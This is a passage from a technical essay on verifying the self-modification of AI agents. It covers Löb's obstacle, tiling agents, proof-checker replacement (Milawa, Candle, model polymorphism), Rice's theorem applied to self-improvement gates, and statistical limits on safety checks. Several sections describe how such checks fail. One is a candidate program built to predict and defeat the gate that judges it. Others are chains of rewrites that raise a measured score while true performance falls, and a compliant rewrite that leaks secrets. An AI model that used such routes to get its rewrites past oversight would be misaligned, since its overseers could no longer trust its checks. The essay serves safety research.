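| Realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues | None, since the agent calculates expected utility directly | The first utility function | The agent's own calculation |
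| Proof-carrying skills | Same specification | The receiver's requirements | The receiver |

A list of properties can set firm limits, but it doesn't rank the controllers that meet them. A utility function does, but it may give a controller that endangers a person a higher score if that controller makes enough deliveries. A checker could require both a proof that the successor stays within the limits and good evidence that it has higher utility.

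For the curtain controller, the makers would first have to replace "always stop for a person" with a limit that a real sensor can meet. If they allowed the robot to miss at most one person in 1,000, the new controller would pass, because it misses one in 2,000. Later rewrites could still double its error rate in exchange for faster deliveries, but they could not exceed the limit.

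## Can the checker of rewrites be rewritten too?

An agent might also want to replace its checker, for instance with one that is faster or accepts proofs in a stronger logic. This is riskier than other rewrites because every later rewrite would depend on the new checker, and a faulty one could approve anything.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) study the problem using the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. The system can replace itself with an updated version, which may include its own replacement mechanism. Benja Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and Ramana Kumar is one of CakeML's developers.

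### When the checker stays fixed

The simplest rule lets the operating system install an update only if it passes two tests:

- A proof shows that the update won't overwrite the file before the next replacement.
- A comparison of the program texts shows that the update has the same replacement mechanism, including the same proof checker, or has none.

The developers need to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions. An invariant then covers every later update: until it is replaced, the running version won't overwrite the file, and it has either the original replacement mechanism or none. The first version satisfies this invariant, and so does any update that passes both tests.

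The developers carry out this induction, and they may use a stronger logic than the system does. The system never has to prove anything about its own checker, because it only compares two texts.

The rule works for safety properties, which the developers can divide into periods, one for each version, but it doesn't work for every liveness property. For example, a warehouse robot could prove that each new version will deliver the waiting boxes unless another update replaces it first. If the robot then updated itself every hour, it might never deliver a box.

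The comparison of texts also rejects every new checker, even one that does the same job faster.

### Why an agent can't simply trust its own proofs

To allow new checkers, the developers can drop the comparison and require a proof that the update and every later update it would permit are safe. A participant in the online debate *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* points out that this "obvious" strategy of requiring a proof for each change is only the starting point of MIRI's work.

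Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves building agents that closely resemble it and have similar goals, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky uses proofs so that the risk of disaster doesn't accumulate with each rewrite. If every rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the agent's goals, a thousand rewrites would have about a 63% chance of ruining them. Proofs from true axioms carry no such risk at each step.

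An agent usually can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do, so it has to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses its actions. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Formal logic provides a simple model of it:

1. The agent reasons in a formal system T. It builds a successor only if T proves that whatever the successor does will be safe.
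2. The successor also uses T. It takes an action *a* only if its checker has accepted a proof in T that *a* is safe.
3. By studying the successor's code, the agent can prove that T proves the safety of any action the successor takes.
4. To conclude that these actions really are safe, the agent needs T to prove, for every *a*, "if T proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe".

The fourth step fails because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □A be the statement, expressed inside T, that T proves A. If T includes basic arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms, then

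if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

So T can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only for statements A that it can prove anyway. If it could do so for every statement of the form "*a* is safe", it would prove every action safe, including driving into a person. When A is "0 = 1", the reflection principle is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proved this about itself would also prove 0 = 1.

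Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a proof of Löb's theorem in twelve lines. It uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, roughly "if T proves this sentence, then A". Suppose that T proves □A → A. In outline, T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose □ψ. Then T proves ψ, and therefore proves what ψ amounts to, which is □ψ → A.
2. T also proves □ψ, because a formal proof is a finite object and T can confirm each of its steps.
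3. T therefore proves A. So □ψ implies □A.
4. By assumption □A implies A, so □ψ implies A.
5. Step 4 has just established ψ itself. T therefore proves ψ, which gives □ψ, and by step 4 that gives A.

### Acting on a proof or falling back

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applies this to an agent with two parts. The suggester, a clever program that nobody fully trusts, proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a default, such as doing nothing. The verifier, a simple program, checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action; otherwise it takes the default.

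Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its default. The agent can't use the same argument to approve a successor of the same design, because T would have to prove the reflection principle for statements of the form "action *a* is at least as good as the successor's default". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so the default would be the worst choice in every situation.

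Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same difficulty when it considers switching to another machine with the same axioms. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it also can't easily prove a rewrite better than waiting. The machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, its future self could prove anything, and might happen to adopt the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that switching now is strictly better than waiting. It could still replace its proof searcher, as long as the old checker examined whatever the new searcher found.

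Simply adding the missing trust can be dangerous. Suppose an agent's goal is to press a button at some point. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and it trusts the reasoning of its later self. If it waits, its later self will either press the button or have proved that it will press it eventually, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. Its later self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

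Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button and avoids the paradox. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents some bad decisions as well as good ones, and any way around it has to keep preventing the bad ones.

### One level of trust for each rewrite

Each agent can avoid this problem by trusting only systems weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, and form each Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because no system in the series proves its own soundness. But after a hundred such rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor by this argument.

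In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite series of sound systems with the direction of trust reversed, so that each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ and the agent never runs out of systems. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every time *t*, a certain finite check succeeds". "The robot never moves when a person is ahead" has this form if the surroundings are computable, since a computer could check the run up to any given time. "The robot eventually presses the button" doesn't, because no finite wait can prove it false. Adding a deadline would make it checkable too. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to expected utility if the agent discounts later rewards and can compute the quantities involved.

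### Two counters that cancel

Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system uses another method, model polymorphism. Safe(*t*, *v*) means that version *v* and any later versions it permits behave safely for *t* updates. Safe(0, *v*) covers only the time before the first update. The developers want to prove Safe(*t*, *v*₀) for the initial version *v*₀ and every number of updates *t*.

The proof uses a series of assumptions LCA(0), LCA(1), LCA(2) and so on, where LCA stands for "large-cardinal assumption". Each is stronger than the one before. The replacement mechanism installs a version *v* only if it receives a proof, in higher-order logic (HOL), of this statement:

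for all *t*, LCA(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, *v*).

Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves the following reflection principle in the proof assistant HOL4:

if HOL proves "for all *t*, LCA(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, *v*)", then for all *t*, LCA(*t* + 1) implies Safe(*t*, *v*).

The assumption in the conclusion is one level higher than the one in the proof, as Gödel's theorem requires. The developers can now reason about *v*₀ in three steps:

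1. They verify directly that *v*₀ is safe until its first update, which is Safe(0, *v*₀).
2. For *t* + 1 updates, they assume LCA(*t* + 1). Any version *v* that *v*₀ installs comes with the required proof, so the reflection principle gives Safe(*t*, *v*).
3. If every version that *v*₀ can install is safe for *t* updates, then *v*₀ is safe for *t* + 1. So LCA(*t* + 1) implies Safe(*t* + 1, *v*₀).

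Together these steps show that for all *t*, LCA(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, *v*₀), which is exactly what *v*₀ requires of its updates. An update with the same kind of mechanism can therefore use the same argument, and so can the update after that. The reflection principle raises the level of the assumption by one, while each update leaves one fewer update to cover, so the two changes cancel.

For three updates, the levels run as follows.

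| Version | Updates still to cover | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₀ | 3 | LCA(3) |
| *v*₁ | 2 | LCA(2) |
| *v*₂ | 1 | LCA(1) |
| *v*₃ | 0 | LCA(0) |

The assumptions go down one level at a time, like the systems from T₁₀₀ to T₀. But *t* is a variable in the proof, so a single proof covers any number of updates, and nobody has to choose that number in advance. Every version can use the same logic and the same acceptance rule.

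### The price in axioms

A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. LCA(0) requires only a collection big enough to hold HOL's basic infinite type. LCA(*n* + 1) requires a collection of strongly inaccessible size that contains a strictly smaller collection satisfying LCA(*n*). So LCA(3) assumes three strongly inaccessible sizes, each larger than the last.

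These enormous sets serve only to justify trust in the logic. Inside a collection of strongly inaccessible size, one can build a model of HOL, a mathematical structure where all of HOL's axioms hold. Kumar and others had already shown that every theorem of HOL is true in such a model. Fallenstein and Kumar's software then proves that a given statement means the same inside the model as outside. Under LCA(*t* + 1) there is a model in which LCA(*t*) holds, and this gives the reflection principle. The software may construct a slightly different model for each *t*, hence the name model polymorphism.

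To guarantee safety for any number of updates, the developers have to assume LCA(*t*) for every *t*. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that even one strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Fallenstein and Kumar show that adding the assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists would be enough. A Mahlo cardinal has a vast number of strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. Set theorists often work with this assumption, and logicians have used it to study type theory.

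The assumption becomes part of the trusted base, and if it is false, the guarantee no longer holds. But the developers make it only once, no matter how many updates follow. For an operating system, an error in the processor model or the specification seems much more likely to cause a failure than a false assumption here.

### Provers that replace their checkers

Milawa, a proof assistant, replaces its own checker. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how it starts with a 1,700-line Lisp kernel and moves through a series of more powerful checkers, numbered from level 2 to level 11. Level 2 accepts propositional logic steps that the original checker needs spelled out in more detail, and level 11 accepts whole tactics, which are procedures for solving common kinds of problem. Before Milawa installs each new checker, the current one must accept a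 proof that the new one is sound.

As Fallenstein and Kumar explain, this proof shows that any statement the new checker accepts was already provable according to the old one. The acceptance test is syntactic, meaning that it concerns only which statements have proofs. The old checker never has to prove that provable statements are true, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. Like refinement, the test is transitive, so the level 11 checker can prove nothing that the original kernel couldn't prove in principle. However, its proofs may be much shorter, which can save a great deal of work.

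The original kernel still has to be shown sound, which Davis and Myreen did outside Milawa, in HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that a purpose-built Lisp system runs the code correctly. The Lisp system has 8,200 lines of verified machine code and an unverified 200-line C program. Their final theorem is that Milawa never proves a false statement on this system, whatever replacements it makes.

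A semantic test would require a proof that every statement the new checker accepts is true. This would allow the new checker to use stronger axioms, but the Löbian obstacle applies, so the test needs something like model polymorphism. Fallenstein and Kumar proposed a version of HOL that people could extend in this way, and left the comparison with Milawa's method to future work.

| Test for a new checker | What the agent must establish | What can change |
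|---|---|---|
| Same text | The new checker is identical to the old one | Nothing |
| Syntactic | The old logic could already prove whatever the new checker accepts | Speed and length of proofs |
| Semantic | Whatever the new checker accepts is true | The logic itself, including its axioms |

Candle, which runs the CakeML compiler internally, keeps its proof-checking kernel fixed. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar describe it as a verified clone of HOL Light, an established proof assistant. They proved in HOL4 that every fact its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers sessions in which users add their own code, because none of that code can alter the kernel.

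### An agent in Botworld

Kumar and Fallenstein next tried to build an agent that uses model polymorphism, with a grant that the Future of Life Institute lists at $36,750. The agent would operate in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) says the agent should be able to turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same overall design. "Safe" might mean that a certain robot survives. The agent could also raise the minimum utility it demands over time.

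The agent has the suggester–verifier design. By 2017, Botworld had been formally defined in HOL4, the agent had been designed, and part of its correctness had been proved. Candle, which was to check the suggester's proofs, was unfinished, as was the library for model polymorphism.

The verifier has to run the suggester, which it receives as data. CakeML had no verified way to do this, so the team copied the suggester's code into the agent's program in advance. The suggester's proofs were also large, because each needed its own copy of Botworld's definition, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism. The 2015 reflection software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions, so the team began an alternative that treated as many definitions as possible as axioms.

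Theoretical work had not predicted some of these problems. MIRI's *New paper* reports that the most important unexpected difficulties in the 2015 work came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object. Soares (2016) wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that progress on the follow-up was "slow going" because HOL itself needed more development.

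Kumar and Fallenstein still thought the agent was possible. They estimated that finishing it would take 4 person-years, on top of the more than 25 that went into the tools it relied on. They appear never to have finished it. CakeML's developers have since supplied two of the missing tools by completing Candle and adding Eval, which executes new code while a program is running. The estimate may therefore be too high today, but nobody has tested it by building the agent.

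### A recent attempt

A software repository from 2026, emberian's *svenvs*, uses Candle to control an AI system's changes to itself. Its README promises a machine-checked guarantee for every self-modification, "up to and including upgrading the proof-checker itself". The details further down are more modest:

- **Run:** a program adds a new rule of inference to its own toolkit, after a proof that the rule is safe. Candle's kernel stays the same.
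- **Proved but not run:** the system replaces the kernel with a sound extension while it is running.
- **Assumed:** a sound kernel can certify a successor with a stronger logic. The project calls this assumption "loeb_reflection".

The demonstration has a fixed checker, and the project takes the Löbian step as an assumption. According to the README, the proof is missing because of limited processing power and memory, since it would go through the heavy software for large-cardinal assumptions. That is plausible, given the slowness that Kumar and Fallenstein reported in 2017. The automatic tests that run after each change to the repository don't recheck the parts that involve Candle or CakeML. The project is useful evidence that a verified prover can control changes to other code, but it doesn't solve the hard case of the operating system.

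### Changing the logic

Some logicians have looked for a kind of trust that Löb's theorem doesn't forbid. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a machine that may act once it has proved a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine can conclude that A is provable, but it can't infer A from that. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed.

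Letting the machine act whenever it knows that A is provable wouldn't help if it had proved "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. Weaver instead adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. In this logic A implies that A is assertible, but the reverse doesn't hold in general. The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and Löb's theorem doesn't turn this into a contradiction. A separate rule lets the machine act on "A is assertible" wherever it could act on A.

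This works for an assistant that only proves theorems. Weaver finds it much harder to handle a successor that takes actions, because the machine has to endorse all the successor's future judgements at once. One of Weaver's answers is to restrict which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. The other is an endless series of agents that all use the same system. Agent *i* acts when it can prove that its action makes success assertible to degree κᵢ, meaning that "it is assertible that" is repeated κᵢ times. The degree falls by one from each agent to the next.

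Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so the constants κᵢ have no definite values. Weaver calls the construction nonstandard and suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. Even if one accepts this, the agent never proves that its successor will succeed, only that success is assertible to some degree. Its designers have to decide that such a proof is good enough to act on.

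In the usual logics of belief, an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A. The proof of Löb's theorem needs this rule, and Ahrenbach's two logics drop it for both belief and knowledge. An agent can then hold that whatever it knows is true, and that its beliefs never contradict each other, without Löb's theorem applying.

The logics are meant for human-like agents with imperfect information, and it's hard to see how a proof checker could use them. Step 2 in the proof of Löb's theorem relies on the fact that if T proves a statement, T can also prove that it proves that statement. Any system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs can establish this, so the designers of a checker can't simply leave it out.

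### Is a fixed checker enough?

Other critics doubt that agents need to solve the problem. The funder Open Philanthropy asked experts to assess Fallenstein and Kumar's paper and published the results as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). An external reviewer called the paper an important milestone, but noted that it contained no worked example of a self-updating program and apparently no executable proof checker inside HOL.

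One of the internal reviewers expected advanced AI systems to rely mainly on heuristics and to use logic only where it helps. Even for agents that work by proof, the reviewer saw easier ways to avoid the problem. Designers could add enough reflection axioms for any finite number of successors, or let the agent improve only certain modules, as long as the modules kept some fairly weak properties.

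Soares replied for MIRI that its researchers had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help with this problem. He accepted that finite trust helps "in a sense". But MIRI wasn't planning to build AI systems out of theorem provers, and he agreed that practical systems almost certainly wouldn't be based on logic. He saw the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of how any reasoner can sensibly trust itself. He argued that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work.

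Using probabilities doesn't automatically close the gap. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduces a probabilistic approach devised by Paul Christiano, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. More recently, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, which a later section discusses.

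The reviewer's suggestions are strong engineering advice. An agent that started with a billion levels of trust and used one every second would take about 32 years to run out. Rewrites that don't change the checker's text needn't use any levels, if the designers have verified the fixed-checker rule. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, likewise proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to each modification, so that people can establish properties of the whole system.

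A fixed checker also leaves an agent free to improve its planning, learning and search for proofs, because the checker only has to recognise valid proofs. Milawa's test would let the agent speed up the checker too, and could even allow some repairs, since a checker that wrongly accepts certain statements can be replaced by one that rejects them.

An agent with a fixed logic can't adopt a new axiom on its own authority. If the warehouse robot needed one, its makers could examine the axiom and install a new checker. That would be slow, but a robot that moves boxes would probably never need a new axiom. The restriction matters more for the agents that MIRI had in mind, which might outgrow their makers' ability to judge new axioms.

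## What can no checker of rewrites do?

Every checker described so far rejects some good rewrites. A perfect checker would accept every good rewrite and reject every bad one, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation rules out such a checker for programs in general.

### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is behavioural if it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. "Doubles its input" is behavioural, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. Rice's theorem says that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

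The proof relies on Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checker could determine, for every controller, whether it ever commands the warehouse robot to go when a person is ahead. For any program A, we can write a controller that runs A and then, if A stops, commands "go" whatever the sensors read. If A never stops, this controller never issues a command. The controller therefore breaks the rule exactly when A stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

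The robot faces only four situations, but that doesn't help a checker, because a program may compute for any length of time before it responds. If the makers require each controller to be a four-row table, the difficulty disappears, because a checker can read the rows. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out a procedure that answers correctly for some programs and gives up on the rest, or a proof about one particular program.

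### A candidate that does the opposite

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of argument to agents that propose changes to themselves. A program V, the gate, takes the present agent *p* and a candidate *q* and always returns "accept" or "reject". A score J, which may not be computable, measures how good an agent really is. The gate is sound if it accepts only candidates that score higher than *p*, and complete if it accepts all such candidates.

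The proof that no gate is both uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0. The candidate *q* runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

| Verdict of V(*p*, *q*) | Output of *q* | Score of *q* | Failure of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a candidate that is no better |
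| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected an improvement |

A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof also explicitly constructs the bad candidate, which resembles a system that has learned to predict its evaluator.

The theorems also rule out several apparent workarounds. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, without judging each one, still fails because the program that generates the list can include a candidate that depends on the gate's choice. A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time fails because an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin flips and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still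 exists. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human, since a human is not a program that always halts.

### Time limits

Checking becomes possible if the gate evaluates a limited number of candidates, each only on what it does within a fixed number of steps T. The gate can then simulate every candidate for T steps and pick one that scores higher than the present agent. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate before answering, and that takes more than T steps.

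However, the gate's decisions are now correct only for the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of rewrites in which that score rises at every step while the true score falls. The chain for ten tasks is as follows.

| Version | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

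Each version speeds up one task but can no longer do another that its predecessor solved slowly. Nothing in this chain is adversarial or refers to itself. The paper recommends an occasional evaluation with a longer time limit because it would reveal the loss.

### Must a safe agent stop changing?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws the most sweeping conclusion from theorems of this kind. It models self-modification as a fixed rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor both have a safety property P or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "Φ doesn't change whether this program has P" instead of to P itself.

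Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. Adding supervisors wouldn't help, according to the paper, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need its own supervisor. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes only that Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle limit recursive self-improvement, without ruling it out.

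The conclusion about lasting safety doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem covers all programs, safe and unsafe, and the question can still be easy for programs already known to be safe, which are the only ones the conclusion concerns. In the paper's example, P is "gives an answer for every input", and Φ turns every program into one that gives no answer except possibly on input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

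A system can also keep changing and stay provably safe. Suppose each version of the robot displays a version number one higher than the last, and Φ leaves the controller unchanged whenever the controller is a particular four-row table that meets the specification. A robot that starts with that table keeps changing its behaviour, but a short induction proves that every version is safe. Φ can still make other safe programs unsafe, as the theorem requires, since this robot never becomes one of those programs.

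Another theorem in the paper is that any honest verifier with a limited view can be fooled forever. Such a verifier checks a program's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, so a program can behave well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a sound objection to testing, but not to a proof based on the program's text.

### Writing programs so that proofs exist

For decades, compiler developers have dealt with Rice's theorem by giving up completeness. CompCert stops with an error when a validator can't confirm a translation, and programmers then write the code differently. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose the same policy for AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that designers can start from a finite set of components and operations they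 have proved safe, and combine them into infinitely many systems that are safe by construction.

One of Melo and colleagues' constructions is a filter. A program called a judge checks whether each output is acceptable for its input before the output takes effect. If the judge rejects the output, the system substitutes a default that the judge accepts. For the warehouse robot, the judge is the table of acceptable commands, and the planner behind it can be arbitrarily obscure. They also require the planner to halt, because otherwise the robot might wait forever for a command.

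The filter shows that Rice's theorem sometimes restricts an agent very little. Suppose a planner is safe but nobody can prove it. Adding the filter leaves its commands unchanged, because the judge approves all of them, and makes safety easy to prove. The checker still rejects the original planner, but it accepts the filtered version, which behaves the same way and needs only the extra computation to run the judge.

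This works only for properties that a judge can enforce one output at a time, and "always eventually gives an answer" is not one of them. For any fixed sound proof system, there is a program that answers on every input, but the system can't prove that this program, or any other that computes the same function, always answers. An agent that insists on such proofs therefore loses some behaviours.

A checker may also miss improvements. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that requires proofs is sound but misses infinitely many improvements under their simple score. With that score, the missed cases all involve a current agent that runs forever on input 0 when no available proof establishes this. If the current agent is known to stop and output 0, running a better candidate until it outputs 1 proves that the candidate is better. Missed improvements are harder to avoid with richer goals.

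Gumbau Mezquita treats both restricted rewriting rules and proof-carrying code as sacrifices. Restricting Φ to permitted transformations can take a system outside the theorem's scope, but it limits how the system can improve. Demanding proofs blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long, and the agent has to wait while the checker works. These sacrifices reduce speed and opportunity, but the theorems don't show that a proof-based checker will ever accept an unsafe rewrite or run out of good ones to accept.

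Gumbau Mezquita objects to Melo and colleagues that checking one finite machine may take impossibly long, and that no procedure can decide safety across all possible finite machines. Both points hold for arbitrary machines, but a designer can still prove one theorem about a family of machines built for the purpose. One proof about the compiler for sums, for example, covers infinitely many expressions.

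### When each check can fail

Many checkers rely on evidence instead of proof, so each of their decisions carries some chance of error. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% risk of a fault, as in the previous section's example, the chance of no fault is about 37% after 1,000 rewrites and about 0.005% after 10,000.

The total risk stays small only if the checks become stricter as the chain grows. Suppose the chance of error at step *n* is at most 0.01/*n*². The chance of any error, ever, is then at most

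0.01 · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 · π²/6 ≈ 0.0164,

which is below 1.7% even for an endless chain. This bound doesn't require the errors to be independent. But the checks soon have to be extraordinarily good. At step 100 the permitted chance of error is one in a million, and to support that figure by testing alone, with 95% confidence, the makers would need about three million independent tests without a failure. At step 1,000 they would need 300 million.

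Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can become this strict and still let the agent improve. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe rewrite at step *n*, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts a safe one. The paper sets two conditions:

- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, so the total risk stays bounded.
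- The sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite, so the agent never runs out of accepted rewrites.

A statistical classifier measures some features of a rewrite and uses them to guess whether it is safe. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe rewrites overlap, meaning that any range of measurements found among safe rewrites is also found among unsafe ones. A stricter classifier then has to reject more safe rewrites too. Under a further condition on the overlap, TPRₙ is at most C · δₙ^β for some constants C and β, with β less than 1. If δₙ falls like 1/*n*ᵖ for any *p* > 1, the sum of the TPRₙ is finite, so the second condition fails.

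Suppose the measurements follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the δₙ add up to at most 1 over a million steps. The best classifier accepts about 87 safe rewrites in total, even if all million proposals are safe. A gate that accepts half of the safe rewrites and never accepts an unsafe one would let through 500,000. Under the stricter schedule of 0.01/*n*², the best classifier would accept on average only about a quarter of one safe rewrite, however long it runs. The theorem doesn't cover schedules that fall more slowly, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), but the limits over a finite number of steps still apply.

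Scrivens shows that a proof-based gate can meet both conditions. Suppose a robot's present controller keeps it at least a distance *m* from every obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios. Suppose also that changing the controller's parameters by a distance *d* moves the robot's path by at most L · *d*. Any change smaller than *m*/L then moves the path by less than *m*, so the robot still hits nothing. The gate only has to measure the size of the change. In a test on the language model GPT-2, with "safe" defined by a limit on prediction error, all 50 changes inside the permitted region were safe. The gate would have refused all 100 changes tested outside the region, although 92 of them were also safe. The test used an estimate of L with a safety margin, not a proved bound.

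The contrast between statistics and proof is less sharp than the paper suggests. The proof-based gate reads all the parameters and accepts only changes near a controller already known to be safe. No change in that region is unsafe, so the overlap that the classifier faces doesn't exist there. A classifier with the same information could apply the same rule. The makers know from the proof that such a region exists and how large it is. The second condition also counts safe changes whether or not they are useful. An agent confined to a small region around its first controller could accept changes forever and hardly improve, unless someone proved a new region safe around a later controller.

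An error in a shared specification affects every proof, so this arithmetic doesn't cover it. If the warehouse robot's specification leaves out deliveries, all thousand proofs leave them out too. Suppose the makers think there is a 5% chance that the specification contains a serious mistake. Neither perfect checking at every step nor more proofs from the same specification can reduce that 5%, and with the schedule above, the bound on the total risk becomes about 6.7%. Only a check from outside the specification, such as watching whether any boxes arrive, can expose the mistake.

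### Small misjudgements that grow

An agent that judges its own rewrites by expected utility can also get worse even if its utility function has no fault. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent keeps its goals if its first policy is exactly optimal. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study what happens if the policy is only nearly optimal.

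In their model the agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so a unit earned at step *t* counts as γᵗ⁻¹ units at the start. The most it can expect in total is 1/(1 − γ). The agent's first policy, including all the rewrites it will lead to, falls short of the best possible by at most ε. By step *t*, the expected loss compared with keeping the first policy can be as large as

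min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The proof is that a loss of *x* from step *t* onwards counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ · *x* at the start, and this must be at most ε. So *x* is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹, and it also can't exceed the greatest possible loss. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the greatest possible loss is 10, and the limit on *x* grows as follows.

| Step | Largest possible expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
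| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues give an example that nearly reaches the limit. Each policy hands over to the next, and all act perfectly until about step 66, after which the agent earns nothing. Because later rewards are discounted, this collapse lowers the total value measured from the first step by less than 0.01. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster.

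Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in the example, however often it rewrites itself. Limited errors in its beliefs or discount factor also cause a loss that doesn't increase with time. Such an agent has no reason to accept a successor that is worse by its own slightly mistaken standards.

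These are worst cases. The model lets the agent make any change to itself at any time, assumes that nobody outside corrects it, and limits its errors without assigning them probabilities. An ordinary agent might decline much more slowly or not at all. The result matters most if the makers care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable.

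A checker could prevent the decline by counting each successor's utility from the moment of the rewrite. If it rejected any successor that did more than 0.01 worse than the first policy would do from that point, the loss could never exceed 0.01. It would have to compare each successor with the first policy, not the latest one, because small losses could otherwise add up, as they did with the robot's coin.

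## How can a correct rewrite break secrecy?

Even a checker that approves only true refinements can let an agent start leaking secrets. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* gives the example of a company's email server. The specification lets the server list an employee's messages in any order, so that programmers can pick whichever is fastest, such as the order in which the disk stores them. But it also allows a server that reads the boss's inbox and orders the employee's messages according to what it finds there. Every list is correct, yet an employee who knows how the order is chosen learns something about the boss's mail.

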